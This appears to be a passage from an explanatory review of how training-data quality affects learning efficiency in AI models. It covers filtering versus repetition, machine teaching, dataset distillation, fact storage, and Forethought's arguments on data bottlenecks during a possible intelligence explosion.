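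Goyal and colleagues also fitted a curve to each band of quality. Based on these curves, the best choice for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, was to keep the top 10 percent of the data for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20 percent up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. It is unclear how far these thresholds apply to larger collections, which they list as a limitation. Because their models learn by comparing pairs with one another, repetition might also do less harm in a larger collection.

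In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found a similar reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, for as long as more training helped, and measured loss on three collections of cleaner text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of them.

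The strictest filter left only 2.1 percent of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so training on 10 billion tokens would have repeated that text about 700 times. The experiment also measured the lowest loss each dataset could give with unlimited computation, whereas learning efficiency depends on the result for a given amount of computation. With less computation, the filtered versions still gave better results.

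Even so, junk text did surprisingly little harm. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the original sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. Models with 330 million parameters performed better with the scrambled pages than with the original sample alone, except at the largest amount. A scrambled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

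A possible explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to learn the patterns in junk without disturbing what it learns from good text. Mohri and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple network. The proof assumes the network can tell the different kinds of text apart, so it doesn't cover false statements that look like good text. Mohri and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so most of the bad text seems irrelevant rather than wrong.

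To estimate when filtering stops helping, they compared training on unfiltered samples of up to 10 billion tokens with training on the same samples after RefinedWeb's fairly loose filter. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest unfiltered sample to overtake a model trained on the filtered version, and about ten passes over the largest. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 1e30 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes 1e28 FLOP, 100 times less, so basic cleaning should still help at that scale. But the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and a stricter filter could lose its advantage sooner because it leaves less text.

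### Repeating good text successfully

The case for strict filtering at scale comes mainly from *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025). They compared DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, with the RefinedWeb text it was selected from, which is about ten times as large. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the RefinedWeb text at several scales, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

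This required doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. At the usual setting, ten passes over the same text gave a score of 48.9 on the core tasks from *DataComp-LM*. Doubling the weight decay raised the score to 52.3, compared with 55.0 for a single pass over ten times as much equally good text. Some of the damage from repetition in other experiments may therefore come from training settings chosen for fresh text.

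The result fits the repetition formula. Ten passes over 25 billion tokens are equivalent to about 197 billion fresh tokens, so a model needed to learn only 1.3 times as much per token from DCLM-Baseline as from RefinedWeb for DCLM-Baseline to win. In earlier comparisons, its estimated advantage was a factor of 2 or more. Fang and colleagues expect the ranking to change when data is much scarcer than computation, because a few passes over the loosely filtered dataset would then be better than very many over the strictly filtered one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) also recommends loosening the filter rather than repeating scarce good text too often.

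Instead of using a single cut-off, developers can repeat the best documents several times, include decent ones once and drop the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this with models of 7 billion parameters. Repeating better documents more often worked best when good text was scarcer, but using each of the best documents once worked about as well when it was plentiful.

Developers can also use more computation to get more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, stronger regularisation (such as weight decay), larger models and averaging over several separately trained models. At 200 million tokens, the combination needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. Fitted curves predict that the improvement will persist with more data. However, the combination saves data by using more computation, so it doesn't raise learning efficiency in the sense used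 here.

### Does overtraining make filtering worse?

Patel and Han suspect that large models need less filtering. They add that leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as would be optimal if only training costs mattered, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They think strict filtering is even more harmful with this "overtraining", which uses up good text faster.

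Fang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because models with more tokens per parameter could repeat the strict set more times before losing their advantage. Chai and Xiong found the same pattern, and their measurements help reconcile the two views. In their experiments, the number of passes at which repeats fall to half value grew with tokens per parameter raised to the power 0.24.

For a fixed amount of computation, raising tokens per parameter 100-fold means training a model a tenth of the size on ten times as many tokens. If the stock of text is also fixed, the model makes ten times as many passes over it, but the tolerable number of passes grows only about threefold (100 to the power 0.24). Overtraining therefore favours looser filters in this case, though less than the tenfold increase in passes alone would suggest. Leading models may use well over the 300 tokens per parameter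 that Chai and Xiong tested.

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that giving good text more weight can make overtrained models worse when data is limited. Its formula for the combined effect of data quality and repetition predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens, with an average error of 0.15 percent. A developer could use such a formula to choose a filter for a large training run without testing every option.

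### Reasons the gain could grow

Better data could also make models improve faster with scale, as switching from LSTMs to Transformers did. Epoch AI raises this possibility but does not measure it.

The image experiments provide some evidence that the gain grows with more training. In the curves fitted by Goyal and colleagues, the part of the error that more data can remove is proportional to the number of samples raised to a power, which was −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.14 for the web data overall. If the two curves are otherwise the same, the number of ordinary samples needed to match the best data grows as the number of good samples to the power 0.18/0.14, or about 1.29. The number of ordinary samples needed per good sample therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in good samples. But this applies only while the good data is fresh. By the fourth pass, the model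 was learning less from the best tenth than it would have from new data of much lower quality.

A steeper curve would therefore help most if developers could make more good text. In the example above, suppose a model rewrites each page in the best 1 percent until there are five versions, each as useful as a new page. Repeating the resulting 5 trillion tokens ten times is then as useful as training on 39 trillion fresh tokens, up from 16 trillion. The advantage needed over the best 10 percent falls from 2.9 to 1.2. Real rewrites are surely less useful than this because they contain mostly the same facts, though rewritten pages worked better than repeated ones in the small *BeyondWeb* experiment described earlier.

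Mohri and colleagues suggest that if poor pages contain useful information, adding synthetic text would only delay the point at which those pages become worth including. If poor pages help mainly by preventing memorisation, synthetic text could be better at every scale. The researchers tested neither possibility.

Results for web text may also be a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning probably benefits from scale, because small models may succeed too rarely to learn much. A set of hard problems with reliable answers could then be useless to a small model but very valuable to a large one. Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this.

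### From the experiments to 1e28 FLOP

Researchers have tested the main claims about repetition and filtering only at modest scale:

| Finding | Tested by | Largest relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes cost little | Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters, 178 billion tokens |
| Ten passes over strict data beat one over looser data | Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion parameters, 252 billion tokens |
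| Repeats lose half their value within about ten passes | Chai and Xiong | 361 million parameters, about 108 billion tokens |
| Unfiltered text eventually beats all five filters | Mohri and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, a sample of 670 million tokens |

The largest of these runs, by Fang and colleagues, used about 2e22 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times less than 1e28. Any figure for the larger scale is an extrapolation, but the repetition formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gain from filtering would remain.

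At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 1e28 FLOP would make about 47 passes over DCLM-Baseline, equivalent to 59 trillion fresh tokens. It would make about five passes over the RefinedWeb text, equivalent to 164 trillion. To do as well with DCLM-Baseline, a model would have to learn 2.8 times as much from each token. Until text has to be repeated, learning twice as much per token is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 2. In the earlier comparisons, DCLM-Baseline had a multiplier of about 2 to 2.6 over text cleaned only with rules, which wouldn't be enough.

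A developer would respond by loosening the filter. Keeping the best 30 percent of RefinedWeb instead of the best 10 percent would lower the break-even advantage to 1.4, so some of the gain could remain. If repeated text loses value as quickly as Chai and Xiong found, the filter would have to be looser still. Adding newer web pages, books and synthetic text would allow a stricter filter.

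## How far ideal training data could go

Experiments with filtering and rewriting show how much models gain from text that developers already know how to find or make. The top of Davidson and Houlden's quality range, a factor of 300, is for ideal data, which might look nothing like that text. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science, studies how few examples a learner needs when a perfect teacher chooses them, so it is a natural place to look for an upper limit.

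### A perfect teacher

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a simple task. A learner has to find a threshold on a line from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Points below the threshold are negative and all others are positive.

A learner that sees random labelled points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001, because that many points are about 0.001 apart on average. Suppose the learner places the threshold at the lowest positive point it has seen. It misses by more than 0.001 only if no point fell within 0.001 above the true threshold. With *n* points, the chance of this is 0.999ⁿ, so the learner needs about 3,000 points to be 95 percent sure of being within 0.001.

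A learner that picks its own points does much better. It asks about the middle of the line, finds out which half contains the threshold, then asks about the middle of that half. Ten questions narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original length.

A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a negative point just below it and a positive point just above it.

| Required precision | Random examples (95% confidence) | Learner's own questions | Teacher's examples |
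|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 20 | 2 |

Perfect teaching beats random examples by a factor of 1,500 in the second row and 1.5 million in the third. The theory therefore sets no general ceiling and doesn't justify stopping the range at 300.

However, the number of examples understates how much information the teacher provides. To place two points within 0.001 of each other around the threshold, the teacher has to give their positions to about three decimal places. That takes about 10 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), as much as the ten answers in the middle column. A teacher can leave out irrelevant information, but still needs enough bits to distinguish the correct answer from the alternatives.

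Some rules are also hard to teach with examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defined the "teaching dimension" of a set of possible rules as the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest rule in the set. The examples must rule out every other rule in the set, so that any learner who chooses a rule that fits them all chooses the right one.

The number of examples a teacher needs depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Suppose a forager knows that at most one of 1,000 kinds of berry is poisonous. If one is, the teacher only has to point it out, but if none is, the teacher has to go through all 1,000, because any kind left out could be the poisonous one. If the forager instead knows that exactly one kind is poisonous, a single example is always enough. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that for some natural sets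 of logical rules, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with a helpful teacher.

### Knowing the learner

The two-example lesson only works if the teacher knows the answer. Often the teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that estimates the slope of a line through zero. If the true slope is 2, a learner that simply fits the data needs only one point on the line, such as (1, 2). But many learning methods pull their estimates towards zero to avoid overreacting to noise. A learner with a moderate pull would estimate a slope of 1.33 from the same point. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to exaggerate by showing it the point (1, 3).

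So the best lesson for this learner is a false example, which would mislead a learner without the pull. If the teacher doesn't know how strong the pull is, no finite set of examples teaches the slope exactly, though the teacher can learn about the pull by asking the learner to make predictions. Ideal data for a language model might likewise look odd to people, and it might stop being ideal when the training method changes.

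Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, adds that finding the smallest training set is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Developers can still treat the model as a black box by trying a dataset, training the model on it and measuring the result, but each attempt takes computation.

Zhu also reports an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories separated by a threshold. Researchers used a model of human memory to calculate the best training set. People trained on it later scored 72.5 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for those trained on random examples. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the theoretical factor of 1,500. People forget and judge inconsistently, and the researchers' model of them was only approximate. Current AI models are also imperfect learners, but a developer can study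 them much more closely than a teacher can study a pupil.

### Tiny datasets for neural networks

Researchers have tried to compute ideal training data for real neural networks. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Tongzhou Wang and colleagues tried to replace 60,000 images of handwritten digits with ten artificial ones, one for each digit. They trained a network on the artificial images, measured its errors on the real ones, and changed the pixels of the artificial images to reduce those errors. They repeated this process many times.

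A network trained on the ten images recognised about 94 percent of new digits, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the full set, which is 6,000 times larger. But the network needed the exact starting parameters that the researchers had used to design the images. With random starting parameters, accuracy fell to about 80 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, training on 100 artificial images gave 54 percent accuracy when the starting parameters matched and 37 percent when they were random, compared with about 80 percent for the full set.

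Matching the full dataset's accuracy takes many more images. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) reports doing so with a fifth as many images as the original on CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many on Tiny ImageNet, which is harder. Making the images requires the full dataset and a lot of computation, so the method saves computation only if many networks train on them.

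In *A Label Is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024), Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis found that much of the success of recent dataset distillation methods comes from labels that give a trained model's probability for every category instead of just the right answer. Part of the gain is therefore ordinary knowledge distillation from an existing model.

Another approach, data pruning, keeps real examples but drops those a model learns little from. Error usually falls slowly as a dataset grows, with each tenfold increase in data cutting it by roughly the same proportion. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically that, for a simple network, ideal pruning can make error fall exponentially, meaning that each fixed addition of data cuts it by the same proportion. The learner that picks its own points on the line has the same advantage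 over one that sees random points.

The theory also predicts which examples to keep. The hardest examples are best when data is plentiful, since easy ones repeat what the network has already learned, but easy examples are better when data is scarce, because the network must first learn the basics.

Tests on image datasets partly confirmed the theory. Error fell faster than usual on several of them, but most existing ways of scoring examples worked poorly on ImageNet, which has over a million images. The better methods let the team drop roughly a fifth of the images without much loss in performance, which reduces the data by a factor of only 1.25. Keeping only the hardest examples wouldn't suit web text, where the hardest are often garbled. In *When Less Is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) improved small language models by training them on only 30 percent of the original text, selected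 by how well another model could predict it, but the gain, though useful, was far from exponential.

### Rules and facts

When cases follow a rule, a few well-chosen examples can be enough to teach them all, because the learner can work out the rest from the rule. But a learner can't work out unrelated facts, such as strangers' birthdays, from one another, so a teacher has to present every one.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how models store such facts. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, randomly choosing each person's birthday, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information. They trained models on the biographies and used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits the models had learned.

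Models with up to half a billion parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. By one rough estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters storing 2 bits in each could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a higher capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data.

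Better writing can save some computation even for facts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biographies has 54 words, and 18 of them give the name and the facts. A bare list would cut the reading by a factor of 3. Shortening the list further would mean leaving out facts or using a more compact code.

But a bare list might be a poor way to teach a language model. When the training data had only one biography for each person, models could recite it but could hardly use the facts to answer questions, even after further training on example answers. When the wording varied, they could use nearly everything they had learned, and they also stored slightly more. So these models learned best from text that was longer and repeated its content more than a person would want.

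Ordinary learning combines rules with facts, and the slower part limits the total gain. Suppose a learner spends a share *f* of its computation on facts, which better data can teach 3 times as efficiently, and the rest on rules, which it can teach *g* times as efficiently. The overall gain is

gain = 1 / (*f*/3 + (1 − *f*)/*g*)

| Share spent on facts | Gain if rules improve 30-fold | Gain if rules improve 1,000-fold |
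|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 28 | 231 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Even if ideal data let a model learn rules with no computation, the total gain could reach 300 only if facts took up no more than 1 percent of the original computation. The factor of 3 comes from a single biography, so the table is only an illustration. Many facts in a real field are also connected, and a good explanation can make them easier to learn together. But an expert in machine learning has to know many particulars, such as which methods failed and what a certain error message usually means, and these seem hard to derive from a few principles.

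### What junk costs

Removing irrelevant facts can save much more than writing the relevant ones concisely. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on text in which one eighth of the tokens described people the model was supposed to learn about. The other seven eighths were junk biographies drawn from a set of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn.

After 100 exposures to the useful facts, models trained with junk had stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without it. After 1,000 exposures, they were within a factor of 1.3 of what the models without junk had stored after 100, but this took 80 times as much training as those models had received.

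When the junk seven eighths instead repeated the same 1,000 biographies, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without junk, and the only drawback was the extra text to process. Marking every useful biography with a special token also helped a lot, and 300 exposures were then enough to match the result without junk. These measurements convert to the following amounts of computation.

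| Training text | Computation for about the same useful knowledge |
|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1 |
| With repetitive junk | 8 |
| With random junk, useful text marked | 24 |
| With random junk, nothing marked | more than 80 |

The last figure is among the largest multipliers for data in any controlled experiment, but it measures the gain over text that is almost all worthless. Human education is much better than that, and developers have long filtered out the worst web text. The table also holds the model's size fixed, whereas a developer with 80 times the computation would train a larger model.

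The marked text helps explain why Mohri and colleagues found that junk did so little harm to larger models. Their scrambled pages were easy to tell apart from normal text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's junk looked exactly like the useful biographies until they added the marker. Mohri and colleagues also kept training their models for as long as more training helped, which gave the models time to recover from the junk. Developers could get part of the benefit of cleaning by adding each page's web address to its text, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, so that the model can learn which sites have useful text.

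The gain from cleaning may also change abruptly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats a model as having limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces prediction error most. If dense factual text makes up too small a share of the data, most of that capacity goes to predicting ordinary web text, and the model learns almost none of the facts. It starts to learn them once their share passes a threshold, or once the model is large enough. A little cleaning could therefore help a lot just below that threshold, but much less for a larger model already above it.

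### The cognitive core

If facts limit the gain from ideal data, a developer could try to leave most of them out. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that today's models are so large partly because their training data is so bad. He said that much of a random sample of web text is rubbish, and that models use most of their capacity to memorize it. He would like to remove this memory and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and looks up facts when needed. He guessed that in 20 years such a core might work well with about a billion parameters.

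Leading models are widely thought to have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training a billion-parameter model takes a thousandth of the computation per token that training a trillion-parameter model does, so the potential reduction is more than 300-fold.

The capacity measurements give Karpathy's view some support. If 7 billion parameters can hold Wikipedia and textbooks, a much larger model must be using its extra capacity for something else. That could be junk, but it could also be rarer knowledge or reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters even with 100 passes through the data.

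The strongest doubt is whether reasoning and knowledge can be separated. A researcher who has never heard of a method won't think to look it up, and someone who has to look up every term in a paper will struggle to follow its argument. Phi-4 is perhaps the existing model closest to a cognitive core. It reasons well and stores few facts, but it still has 14 billion parameters.

Very clean data might make it harder for a model to learn general rules. *How much do language models memorize?* reports experiments in which models memorised their training data until their capacity was full, and only then began to generalise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold about 450 gigabytes. The 20.5 billion words that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to Wikipedia and English textbooks take up only about 120 gigabytes as plain text. If the same pattern holds far beyond the 1.5 billion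 parameters tested, a large model might memorise a small, clean dataset instead of learning general rules from it. A small core would avoid this problem. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters pick up facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion, so a smaller model may need more text to learn the same things.

Counting a smaller network as a benefit of better data would also partly double-count a gain, because the largest entry in Davidson and Houlden's list already credits AI with a factor of up to 100,000 for having more data relative to the size of its network. In addition, a small core that reasons as well as today's models would show that the same ability needs less computation, but the estimate is about how much more ability the same computation could produce.

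### Material beyond human skill

The range of possible data quality includes demonstrations of superhuman performance, which people can't provide. Forethought argues in its September 2026 article on data bottlenecks that past improvements in data have only moved it closer to the limit of human quality. Filtering removes text far below that limit, and rewriting produces more text near it. Companies have also started paying for better human work. Scale AI, for example, has moved from crowd workers to experts with formal qualifications, and the start-up Mechanize builds difficult exercises out of real software.

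An AI could create training data better than anything people could write. It could think about a problem for a long time, write down a better solution than it would normally produce, and train its successor to produce solutions of that standard quickly. The successor could then repeat the process from a higher starting point. Learning from verified trial and error already takes models beyond human ability in some areas, because people can often check a solution that none of them could have found.

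Forethought mentions that this thinking would use scarce computation but doesn't estimate how much. Suppose an AI generates 100 tokens of thought for each token of a finished demonstration, and a model of the same size then trains on the demonstration once. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the thinking and training together would take about 34 times as much computation as training on a ready-made text. If the model learned 300 times as much per token from the demonstrations as from ready-made text, it would learn only about 9 times as much per unit of computation.

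Training ten times on the same demonstrations would raise the net gain to about 70 if repeats lost no value. Sharing the demonstrations among many models would raise it further. The resources needed to construct the data therefore don't rule out a large multiplier, but they matter most during a software intelligence explosion, when available computation barely grows and each generation of models may soon be obsolete.

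The teacher in the threshold example needed only two examples because it knew the answer. No one knows the answers at the frontier of research, so an AI there is more like the learner that asks its own questions. That learner still needed 300 times fewer examples than one given random examples, but it got an immediate and correct answer to each question. In AI research, an answer may require a long experiment, and the result may be ambiguous.

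### Teaching newly invented techniques

Forethought describes a second problem, the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it, not just the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. AI systems might therefore match human researchers at using inherited techniques but fall behind them at using their own inventions.

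People have a milder version of the problem, since they too understand a new theory better after decades of explanation. Forethought cites general relativity, which physicists now understand far better than Einstein did in 1917. But people can learn a lot from a single paper, whereas language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in.

An AI could write the missing tutorials, and the amount of text needn't be a serious obstacle. If a model has to be trained on each point 100 to 1,000 times in varied wording, as in the biography experiments, a 10,000-word description of a new technique would become 1 to 10 million words. Even 10 million words is less than a millionth of a 20-trillion-token training run.

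Knowing what to write is harder. Much of the existing material on Transformers records what happened when people tried to use them, including mistakes and fixes that the inventors could not have predicted. To produce equivalent material, AI systems would have to run experiments applying the new technique to many real problems. Synthetic text also tends to work best when mixed with human writing, which would be scarce for the new technique.

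### Does the handicap stay constant?

Forethought concludes that these problems will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In its example, an explosion would otherwise take 4 months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If poorer data makes each step take 50 percent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

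The argument assumes that the handicap is about equal at every step. Forethought's reason is that AI loses the stock of human material only once, so later steps also lack it but lose nothing more. Even if the handicap grew a good deal, the second step in the example could still be faster than the first, because it would have to take six times as long as it otherwise would to be as slow.

Forethought's growth model leaves less room for a growing handicap. It starts with *r* at 1.2, which means that each doubling of software takes about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. Doubled software does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. A handicap that grew by 12 percent with each doubling would cancel this acceleration. Such a handicap would double every six software doublings, for instance rising from 1.5 to 3 while software improved 64-fold.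 As *r* falls, even slower growth in the handicap would be enough to cancel the acceleration.

The handicap could well grow. As AI moves further beyond human ability, people can check less of its work, and mistakes in one generation's material may pass into the next. Better demonstrations may also take more and more thinking to produce. But a more capable AI would need less thinking for a given problem and would notice more of its own mistakes. Forethought expects learning new techniques to take less effort for a similar reason. Once AI learns as efficiently as people do, a short write-up may be enough, and thousands of copies can practise the technique in parallel.

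In a footnote, Forethought considers the opposite possibility, that progress accelerates more than expected once the stock of human knowledge runs out. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress, and this source of increasing difficulty would disappear beyond the ceiling. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because extracting what people know and constructing something new seem like different kinds of task.

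Some evidence might already exist, because data in several fields is now close to the ceiling. Forethought suggests that if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. This would be a weak test, however, because other improvements can hide a slowdown. For example, according to Forethought, the shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but new training methods made up for it.

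A reader of the article raised a more basic doubt about whether the explosion could start before AI learns from as few examples as people do. Good research depends on a sense of which ideas are promising, and researchers have to keep updating that sense from a handful of new results as the field moves. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that humans would keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce, while AI would make up for its weakness with constant testing and far more thinking. That could be enough to start the explosion, but the extra testing and thinking both use computation, which better data is supposed to save.

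Even if the argument about how quickly AI can improve is right, it doesn't establish the quality range, or how far better data can take AI, because improvement can accelerate for a while and still stop early. Forethought gives no estimate of how much more a superhuman demonstration would teach than the best human one.
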